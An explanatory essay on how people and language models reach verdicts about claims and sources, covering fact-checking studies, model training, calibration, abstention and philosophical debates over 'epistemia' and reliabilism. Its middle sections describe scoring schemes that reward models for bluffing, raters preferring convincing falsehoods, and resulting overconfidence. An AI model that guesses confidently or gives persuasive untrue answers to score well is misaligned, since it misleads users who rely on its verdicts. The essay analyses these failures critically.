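# How Human Judgement and Language Models Differ in Evaluating Truth

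## How people and language models reach a verdict on a claim

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time. People now use these models to check claims, rate news sources, summarize documents and pick the better of two pieces of work. A verdict is the answer a person or model gives when asked whether a claim is true, a source is reliable or a piece of work is good. People and models often give the same verdict but reach it in different ways, and scholars disagree about how much the difference matters.

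One view is that models only simulate judgement. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend this view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* by listing seven stages at which human and machine processes diverge. A second view is that a process is good enough if it reliably tracks the truth, however it works internally. The third concerns the whole practice around the model, including the people who choose it, check it and answer for its mistakes.

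In an invented example, someone shares a story with a reader from the Tarn Valley Ledger, a local news site that the reader has never visited and that rarely appears in models' training data. The reader wonders whether the site is reliable and asks a model the same question.

### How a person decides

The reader starts from what she already knows. If she lives in the valley, one glaring mistake about it may be enough for her to reject what she reads. Without such knowledge, she relies on reputation. The meta-analysis *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* reports that experiments have repeatedly found reputation to be among the best predictors of whether people believe what they read online. An unknown site has no reputation, so readers tend to judge it by its appearance.

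In *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News in Italian Population*, 65.0% of respondents said they judge news to be true by the consistency of its content, 63.5% by looking for confirmation in other sources, and 61.4% by considering how reliable the source is.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members, with the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site had an official-looking logo and a bland "About Us" page. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the quality of their conclusions about the College, the fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the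 students 0.16. The students overwhelmingly thought the College was more reliable than the Academy.

The fact checkers did better than the students by looking up the organisation behind the page rather than reading the page more closely. One of them spent eight seconds on it before typing the organisation's name into a search engine. Wineburg and McGrew call this reading laterally, as opposed to staying on a site and reading down it. The groups were small, but the gap between them was too large to attribute to chance.

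Searching for other sources can also mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. In the first of five experiments, encouraging people to search raised the probability that they rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, each participant judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their verdict to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false". The effect was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality results. The fact checkers' advantage therefore probably came partly from knowing which results to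 trust, a skill people don't gain just by being told to search.

Suppose the reader finds that the Ledger has a named owner and a corrections page, but that no other outlet carries its story. She has to weigh these findings against each other, and if she still can't tell whether the story is true, she can decline to give a verdict. Aslett and colleagues allowed for this by offering "could not determine" as an answer.

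### How a model generates an answer

The question reaches the model as a string of characters. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes how the model turns this string into a response. Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a neural network, which outputs a probability for each possible next token. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for" the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

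The probability of a whole answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ to a prompt $c$ is thus a product of many small predictions:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The program can pick a token other than the most likely one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it does. If the network gives "reliable" a probability of 0.6 and "unreliable" 0.3 after "The Tarn Valley Ledger is", sampling in those proportions produces "reliable" twice as often as "unreliable". A user who asks again may therefore get the opposite answer. The 0.6 is the probability that the word "reliable" comes next, which is not necessarily the probability that the site is reliable.

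The network's predictions come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The network learns many facts this way because facts help to predict text. For example, a network that gives "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" will predict better than one that does not.

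Obscure facts are harder for language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model whose probabilities fit that text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The ownership of a small local news site is a similar kind of fact.

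### What later training and tools change

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it generated a similar request about gravity. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, further training on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. After this training, the model responds to a question about the Ledger with text in the form of an answer.

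Training on human preferences then changes which answers a language model is likely to give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the method. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) shifts the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

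People may prefer an answer that is false. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from a preference dataset in which a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The response marked as better falsely states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies", while the one marked as worse is just "Yes". In the Ledger's case, a rater who does not look up the site can judge the answer only by how it reads.

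Developers can do without human raters when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checking function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other. The method is well suited to mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on such rewards alone. The model began to write passages that re-examined its earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained the finished model on verifiable rewards and added training on human preferences in a later round.

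No program can check the Ledger's reliability the way it can check a sum. Some automatic checks don't test whether an answer is true. For example, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a prompt about whether the moon landing was government propaganda. The answer must contain "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe", and any of the three passes the check.

A language model's written reasoning affects its answer, because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already generated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

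Retrieval and tools give a model text from outside its weights. The facts in the weights stop at the date of training, leave out private documents and are sometimes wrong. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, developers can attach a search system that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Developers can also build an agent, which is a model whose output can call other programs. It can generate a search command, receive the results as text and then generate another command. An agent can look up the Ledger's owner much as the fact checkers looked up the College. It can also run into the problem that Aslett and colleagues found, because low-quality search results become part of the text from which it generates its verdict.

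### Truth, evidence and justification

A verdict is true when it matches the facts. "The Ledger is reliable" is true if the Ledger reports accurately, whatever its readers believe. Evidence is anything that makes a claim more or less likely to be true. A logo is weak evidence of reliability because a dishonest site can have one as easily as an honest site. A long record of corrected errors is stronger evidence.

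Justification is the support that evidence and reasoning give to a verdict. A student who chose the Academy because its logo looked nicer would have reached the right verdict without justification. A fact checker could also have justification and still be wrong, if a skilfully forged ownership record fooled them. Warrant is broader and covers anything, other than the verdict being true, that entitles someone to rely on it. Much of the dispute between the three views is about whether a verdict can have warrant when the person or model that produced it has no justification to offer.

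### Reliability, calibration and abstention

Reliability is the tendency of a process to give true verdicts across the cases people use it for. This definition applies to a newsroom, a fact checker and a model. The range of cases matters because a model could be right about nearly every national newspaper and still do no better than chance on sites like the Ledger.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, 80 should be right, and likewise at every other level:

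$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster. When the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Good calibration does not require much discernment. If 60% of local news sites are reliable, someone who rates every site 60% likely to be reliable is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good site from a bad one.

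Reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that training with rewards for checkable answers improves reasoning but leaves models far too confident in their wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. Both groups propose remedies. Ma and colleagues trained accuracy and confidence as separate objectives, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. They tested this method on mathematics and code, so it is unclear how well it would work on questions like the one about the Ledger.

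Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. *TruthRL* (2025) distinguishes it from calibration, because a model trained only for calibration still answers every question and attaches a confidence to each answer.

Whether abstaining pays depends on the scoring. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-\lambda(1-p)$, which is better than abstaining only when

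$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When a test doesn't penalize mistakes, a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language-model tests score answers this way, which in their view rewards models for bluffing. They propose that test-makers state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, so that a threshold of 90% means losing 9 points per mistake. TruthRL instead builds a penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that TruthRL sets this penalty, $\lambda$, at 1, which makes answering worthwhile only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The sensible threshold depends on the stakes. Someone who wants a soup recipe from the Ledger can set it lower than an editor about to reprint one of the site's accusations.

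### Four tasks and three standards

The question "Can a model evaluate information?" covers at least four tasks. One is answering a factual question, such as who owns the Ledger newspaper. Another is rating a source or a claim, such as scoring the Ledger's reliability from 1 to 5. A source and one of its claims can get different ratings, since a careful newspaper sometimes prints a falsehood.

A good summary is faithful to its source whether or not the source is true, so a good summary of a false Ledger article repeats the falsehood. Kalai and colleagues make a related distinction between errors that contradict the user's prompt and errors that contradict the training data or the outside world.

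The remaining task is comparison, such as deciding which of two sites deserves more trust or which of two summaries is better. Developers often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that scores or ranks texts in place of a human evaluator. Jurafsky and Martin note that such judges can also score one text at a time, which is closer to rating. A person or model can correctly pick the better of two poor options, so accurate comparisons do not guarantee accurate ratings.

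On any of these tasks, a verdict can match the truth, the opinion of experts or the opinion of lay people. A model's agreement rate, which is how often its verdicts match those of human judges, therefore means little unless the reader knows who the judges were. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, for example, a model that always agreed with the students would mostly have contradicted the fact checkers.

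To measure whether verdicts are true, researchers need an independent record of the correct ones. A company register can show who owns the Ledger, but no register records whether it is reliable, so researchers usually turn to experts. Aslett and colleagues sent each article to six professional fact-checkers and took their most common verdict as the correct one. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models treat news brands, compares the models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. It treats a match as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof of how reliable an outlet is. Other work uses lay people, such as the 50 adults without training in credibility assessment who took part in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. If experts and lay readers both believed the Ledger was honest while its owner was inventing the quotations, a model that called it reliable would be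 wrong even though it agreed with all of them.

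## The view that language models only simulate judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model can give the same verdict as a person without judging anything. They accept that models produce useful text and are often right, but object that a model extends a text with words that are likely to come next and never checks a claim against the world. On this view, if a model answers that the Tarn Valley Ledger is reliable, it has generated the sort of sentence people write about local newspapers but has not assessed the Ledger.

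The argument relies on the fact that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus illustrate this in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* with an experiment from 1964. Pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and then sorted new photographs correctly. Their success did not show that they could reason about people in any wider sense.

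### Two earlier arguments

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so in their view such a system cannot learn the relation between them.

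In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies very well, though it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar replies followed similar messages in the past. She finds this meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

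Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, focus on truth rather than meaning. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound knowledgeable. Hard bullshit is meant to mislead listeners about the speaker's aims, while soft bullshit is not. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to generate convincing text rather than to represent the world. Showing that ChatGPT is often right would not refute them, since speech produced without concern for truth can still be true.

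Quattrociocchi and colleagues agree that a model trained on text has no access to the world and produces output without regard to whether it is true. Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not repeat that prediction, and by late 2025 they accepted that models routinely pass the Turing test. They therefore argue that models differ from people in how they produce answers, which is harder to observe than whether a model can pass for a person.

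### Text generation as a random walk

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk, a path on which chance decides each step. The path runs through a graph whose points are tokens and whose arrows carry the probability of moving from one token to another. Each answer is one such path. Changing the temperature changes the path but does not add any test of whether the answer is true. Common phrases and familiar ways of framing a subject form dense regions of the graph, and most paths stay within them. A model that repeatedly calls local newspapers trustworthy may therefore seem to hold a stable belief, when on this account it is only repeating common wording.

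Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard ungrounded text as a language model's normal output, because the model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. On this view, hallucinations, or fluent falsehoods, are part of that normal output, although people often treat them as malfunctions. The output is true when the patterns in the training text happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains the output. The researchers expect larger models to estimate probabilities better and write more fluently, but not to start checking claims.

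### The seven fault lines

The authors use the term fault line for the difference between people and models at each of their seven stages of judgement.

The grounding fault is that people and models start with different information. People see faces, hear tones of voice and know what situation they are in, while a model starts from text. Given a transcript of a quarrel, a model might treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, although anyone in the room would have recognised it as a threat. According to the paper, recent models detect sarcasm and emotion better than older ones, but they usually remain below human level and do worse with indirect speech and unfamiliar cultures.

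The next stage is parsing. A person perceives objects, people and intentions, whereas software splits the model's input into tokens without regard to meaning. The paper gives the example of "therapist" being split into "the" and "rapist". It adds that tokenization can break up Chinese characters in ways that lose meaning, and can mishandle prefixes that signal negation. Tokenization can therefore cause errors, but the network's layers then combine the tokens, so a bad split does not have to lead to a bad reading.

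The experience fault is a difference in prior knowledge. People remember particular events, and from early childhood they expect solid objects to stay solid and other people to have beliefs of their own. Models have statistical associations between words instead. The authors say a model may therefore accept a physically impossible event as plausible if such events are common in its training text, or lose track of who is deceiving whom in a story that young children can follow.

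The authors contrast human motivation, which involves goals and emotions, with a model's calculations, which have no aim of their own. They argue that training on human preferences makes a model behave as if it had values without giving it any. In one study they cite, a model systematically rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose. Someone who cared about the harm to the woman would be unlikely to answer this way.

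The causality fault is the difference between people, who reason about what causes what, and models, which rely on correlations. The authors cite studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. If the Ledger's owner also owned the local quarry, a person could ask whether the Ledger would still have praised the quarry under a different owner. The authors argue that a language model can generate a sentence about that possibility but has no causal model to work out the answer.

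Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, including how likely one is to be wrong. Even young children can recognise that they don't know something. The paper argues that models have no such monitor, so "I'm not sure" is simply another likely sequence of words, and that people can refrain from judging while models "must predict". A model does have to generate some token, but that token can begin the sentence "I don't know". The question is whether anything inside the model makes this sentence more likely when the model lacks the answer, which experiments on models' confidence and internal activity can test.

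The last stage is value. A person who judges a newspaper dishonest commits herself and may lose friends or a job if she is wrong, whereas a model loses nothing. When someone challenges the model's verdict, it can only generate more plausible text. The paper gives no test case for this fault, and it is hard to think of one, because the fault concerns responsibility rather than performance. It is also the fault least likely to disappear as models improve.

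*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that the comparison between people and language models is unequal because it includes people's bodies, society and institutions but reduces the model to its text generator.

### Why correct answers do not remove the problem

These papers call the overall result epistemia, a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluating whether something is true. The word has spread beyond the papers. In June 2026 Corriere del Ticino's *Epistemia, nuova malattia* reported that Treccani, the Italian encyclopedia publisher, had recorded it among the new words of the year.

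Epistemia can occur however accurate a model is. A search engine gives the reader several documents and leaves her to decide which ones to trust, whereas a chatbot gives her one finished answer that hides the disagreements among its sources. If she accepts that answer, she has weighed no evidence, even if the answer is correct. The authors consider this lack of evaluation the main harm. They expect the problem to grow as models improve, because more persuasive text makes it easier to mistake fluency for reliability.

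In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has never touched a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows how a diagnosis usually sounds. Patients who found this out would lose confidence in the doctor, however convincing the explanations had been. The comparison works partly because we assume that such a doctor would make dangerous mistakes. If the doctor's diagnoses were right more often than those of other doctors, some patients would still want to see that doctor. They could still reasonably ask who would notice when the doctor was wrong, and the article's argument is stronger on that point.

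For the same reason, they regard retrieval and tools as partial remedies. A model that can search a company register will make fewer mistakes about who owns the Ledger, but they think it still does not believe or understand what it finds and cannot answer for the result. They warn that citations and tools can even make epistemia worse by giving answers more authority while leaving it unclear who is responsible for them. Hicks and his co-authors add that a model generates its database query the same way it generates everything else, so the query can be wrong.

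Quattrociocchi's position on this is not entirely settled. Two months earlier, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, which he co-wrote, described combining models with retrieved evidence or explicit reasoning criteria as a possibly promising way forward. The two papers are compatible if retrieval helps readers more than it changes models. A link to the register lets the reader check the owner's name herself. The December paper does not test whether readers click on such links, or whether a link makes them trust the answer more.

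### What the authors recommend

They first propose changes to how developers and researchers evaluate models. They consider it necessary but insufficient to compare a model's answers with human ones, as most tests do. They would also test how a model handles uncertainty, including whether it asks for missing information, and whether it declines to answer when it should. Other tests would check whether its conclusions change correctly when someone alters a cause, and whether it still performs well when familiar correlations no longer hold. For the Ledger, a tester could give the model an invented newspaper with an honest-sounding name and a record of fabricated stories, and see whether the name or the record determined the verdict.

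These tests would be useful whoever is right about what models are. The authors describe them as probes of the process, although they all test behaviour. Passing them would be better evidence of sound judgement than merely agreeing with experts, but the authors would still need to say whether a model that passed was judging or only simulating judgement more completely.

They want governance rules to cover where organisations may use generated answers, as well as what models may output. Organisations should distinguish between using a model as an assistant and treating its answer as the decision. In high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, a named person should review the output and be accountable for it. They also propose replacing general "AI was used" labels with disclosures about what the system did not do, such as checking sources or tracking uncertainty. Regulators would also need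 a list of epistemic risks, such as the loss of second opinions and peer review when everyone relies on a single system.

The disclosure rule is the hardest of these to apply. A label stating that a model did not open any sources is easy to check against a log, but one stating that it did not track uncertainty is accurate only if the paper's account of metacognition, the disputed part of its theory, is correct.

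They recommend that schools and professional training teach what they call epistemic literacy. Students would learn to distinguish a system that retrieves evidence from one that composes text, to check answers more carefully when more depends on them, and to recognise when to postpone a verdict or consult an expert. Institutions would have to support these habits, for example by requiring a source for every consequential claim. An editor who wants to reprint the Ledger's accusation against a councillor would need more than a model's rating of the Ledger as reliable.

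### What the training objective leaves open

The case for simulation relies heavily on the fact that developers train models to predict the next token. A training objective determines which outputs score well, but not how the network produces them. If the training text contains many sums, a network can reduce its errors by memorising them or by learning to add. Either way it is predicting the next token, but only a network that has learned to add will get new sums right.

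The random-walk description leaves the same question open. In an ordinary random walk, the next step depends only on the current position, but in a language model it depends on the whole text so far, which is why "is" leads to different words after "The capital of France" than after "The Tarn Valley Ledger". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts are possible. No network could store a separate list of probabilities for each text, so it has to calculate them, often for texts that never appeared in its training. The dispute is about what happens during that calculation, which the graph does not describe. One could also describe a pocket calculator as a walk from digit to digit in which every step has a probability of 0 or 1, and it would still be doing arithmetic.

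A language model can give a true answer a much higher probability than a false one even though both come from the same probability distribution, just as a loaded die can land on six more often than on one. The model might do so because it registers something about truth, or only because the true sentence is more common in its training text. Describing the model as a random walk does not settle which explanation is correct.

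Later training weakens the argument further. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also rewards a model for answers that a program finds correct. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that training on human preferences merely adjusts statistical tendencies. But all training of a neural network adjusts its weights, so this doesn't show what the network has learned to do.

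Mathematics is a difficult case for the claim that models lack "any genuine reasoning". OpenAI has published a large collection of mathematical results produced by one of its models, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. TecnoAndroid's *Epistemia, dalla Treccani all'Europa*, an October 2026 article on an Italian technology site, treats this as a significant advance but warns that people may not be able to understand and verify results as fast as models generate them. A proof that only sounds right will fail Lean's check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that Lean is one of the outside constraints their account allows for. However, Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so the model still has to produce one that works.

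All of these authors acknowledge that they do not fully know what happens inside the models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that the procedures behind models' judgements "remain only partially understood". Bender and Koller say much the same about what models represent. Hicks and his co-authors admit that nobody knows how closely a model's numerical representations of words resemble meaning. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the flat claim that a model has no internal mechanism for testing what it generates. The objections leave open whether models have such a mechanism, but they show that a description of the training objective cannot answer the question and that researchers have to examine the models themselves.

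### What could count against epistemia

Several of the fault lines rest on models' mistakes, such as missing a threat or failing at unfamiliar causal questions. But the authors say that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence is well calibrated. Together, these positions make the evidence one-sided, because a model's failures support the theory while its successes are treated only as better imitation.

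A fairer test would specify in advance which result would count against the theory. Bender and Koller describe an example involving BERT, an early language model that did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the test's examples, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to chance because it had been relying on those words. If the score had held up, that explanation would have been wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend tests like this but do not say what result would lead them to withdraw a fault line.

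Part of the difficulty is that the definition of epistemia keeps changing. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, published in PNAS in October 2025, calls it an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Another version of its abstract describes a "tendency to confuse linguistic form with epistemic reliability", apparently in the models. By December the definition had changed to an architectural condition and "not a psychological quirk". In the May 2026 issue of Scientific American, Quattrociocchi called it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models", but his slides from the same month, *Epistemia and the limits of LLMs*, define it as "a systemic condition". Other researchers have used the word for the models' own tendency to mimic knowledge, as in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*.

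These definitions place the problem in the model, in the reader, or in how people and organisations use models, so each definition requires different evidence.

| Where the problem lies | Evidence that could test it | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates plausible text without evaluating truth | Tests in which wording and truth point to different answers; studies of the model's internal activity | Surveys of how much people trust AI |
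| The reader mistakes fluent text for knowledge | Experiments on how often people check, doubt or decline to answer with and without AI | Studies of how the network computes its output |
| An organisation lets generated answers replace evaluation | Comparisons of checking and error correction before and after it adopts AI | A model's accuracy on a standard test |

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the version about readers. They define epistemia as a tendency to accept AI outputs because they sound plausible, without verifying them. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to a language model's answers, which were almost always wrong.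 In one experiment, participants without access declined 44% of the questions, while those with access declined 3%.

This is strong evidence that having an AI answer available can make people less willing to admit ignorance. It is not evidence about whether the model evaluated its answers, because participants saw only the text. It also cannot show that epistemia persists when answers are accurate, since the researchers deliberately chose questions the model would get wrong. They note that they did not test advice that is usually correct.

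Their results also fit poorly with the claim that epistemia is architectural. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With these incentives, those with access to AI gave more correct answers, and they consulted the model less often when they had the choice. Most of the gap in how often participants declined to answer remained. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changed people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their capacity for it. The architecture was the same with and without the incentives, so at least part of the effect depends on the reader's motives.

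The December definition requires both a system that does not evaluate truth and a situation in which its plausible answers replace evaluation by anyone else. If an editor verifies every statement a model generates about the Ledger, the second condition is not met, whatever the model's architecture. To show that epistemia is common, researchers would therefore have to observe newsrooms, clinics and classrooms and find out how often people stop checking once a model supplies the answers.

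## The view that reliably tracking the truth is enough

Philosophers called reliabilists think a verdict is worth relying on when the process behind it tends to produce true verdicts, whether or not anyone can explain how the process works. On this view, someone deciding whether to see Quattrociocchi's imaginary doctor, who has read millions of reports but never touched a body, should first ask how often the doctor's diagnoses are right.

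### Justification without reasons

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs because they mostly lead to the truth, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization do not because they often lead to error. The theory, called process reliabilism, also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has more justification for believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses are wrong more often.

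The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman sets no minimum success rate, because he thinks the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point.

Memory and reasoning can't be expected to give true beliefs when they start from false ones. Goldman therefore requires them only to be conditionally reliable, meaning that they mostly produce true beliefs from true inputs. The inputs must also be justified. A language model that reasons well from bad search results is conditionally reliable, but its verdicts will often be false.

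On this account, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. For example, she may have learned a date from a reliable book and forgotten where she read it. Internalists disagree, because they think justification depends on reasons available to the believer. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the internalist side, arguing that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones, and that people rely on the internalist standard whenever they pass knowledge on. Quattrociocchi's complaint that a model never evaluates its claims is most persuasive to an internalist. A reliabilist would first want to know whether the lack of evaluation leads to more errors.

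Reliability alone may not be enough. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses the clairvoyance problem, which is that many people would hesitate to call someone's beliefs justified even if they came from a reliable power of clairvoyance.

Goldman considers a related case, in which a man's trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. He ignores them and keeps believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman judges these beliefs unjustified, so he adds the condition that a belief is justified only if no other reliable process available to the person, such as weighing the evidence he already had, would have led him to drop it. A reader who trusts a model about the Tarn Valley Ledger despite good evidence that it invents facts about local newspapers fails this condition, even if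 that evidence turns out to be misleading.

### Thermometers and language models

Goldman's theory is about beliefs, and a thermometer has none, so the justified belief belongs to the person who reads it. The philosopher Duede notes that scientists who take a temperature, or use a computer to multiply many large numbers, are generally justified in relying on the result without working it out again. Scientists often appear to use deep learning, the technology behind language models, in the same way.

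If a language model is an instrument, its users don't have to settle whether it understands anything. But the comparison with a thermometer is weak in other respects. Physics explains why mercury rises and at what temperatures a mercury thermometer stops working, while nobody has a comparable theory that predicts which subjects a language model will become inaccurate on. A thermometer also responds to changes in what it measures, whereas a model without a search tool will go on producing the same answers about the Ledger even if the site's owner starts inventing quotations tomorrow.

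The model is connected to the Ledger through text that people wrote earlier. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this connection supports a model's output only where correction towards the truth survives training. People challenge each other's claims and retract mistakes, but a model could learn how news reports usually read without retaining which of them turned out to be false. The paper predicts that training preserves general patterns of writing more consistently than it does a claim's source or the evidence against it.

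A language model also differs from a thermometer because its output consists of sentences. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) therefore rejects both usual categories, instruments and testimony. Accounts of instruments concern how people read signs, such as the height of a column of mercury, while accounts of testimony traditionally assume a human speaker. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) instead classifies beliefs by how people treat the output, particularly whether they take it at face value. For a reliabilist, a reader who accepts whatever a model generates about the Ledger uses a different process from one who treats the answer as a reading from an error-prone detector, and the second process may be more reliable even though the model is the same.

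### Whether models have beliefs

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that models believe and know things. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that mental states come in networks, so answering a question correctly is evidence of knowing the answer, and acting is evidence of having intentions and goals. They conclude that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

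Cappelen and Dever treat a model's answers to questions as evidence that it has a mind, and do not claim that having a mind consists of answering questions. If we see a man standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect him of murder, although he could be innocent. Similarly, they think Bender and Koller's octopus shows only that linguistic evidence can mislead. Teachers infer what students know from their exam answers, so Cappelen and Dever think anyone who refuses to make the same inference about a model should explain why.

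A model has no senses, which might suggest that it has no evidence, but Cappelen and Dever reply that the training text is its contact with the world. They suggest that a model believes a claim because training has disposed it to generate that claim, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They don't think training amounts to telling the model facts, because it does not yet understand English at that stage. They compare the disposition to a speaker's sense of grammar, which also comes from long exposure to language and lets people tell that a sentence is ungrammatical before they can explain why.

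The comparison has an important limit. The way people speak largely determines what is grammatical, so someone who hears enough speech has observed the relevant facts directly. Whether the Ledger is honest does not depend on how people write about it. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the differences between human and model training might matter, and leave the question open.

Their starting observation is also open to doubt. They argue that people are excellent at detecting mental states, so the widespread impression that chatbots answer questions is strong evidence that they do. But *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so people's ability to detect mental states may not work well on machines trained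 to produce human text.

Interpretationism is another way to argue for the stronger claim. Lederman and Mahowald define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that a system can meet this condition without being conscious or intelligent, so even very simple creatures could qualify.

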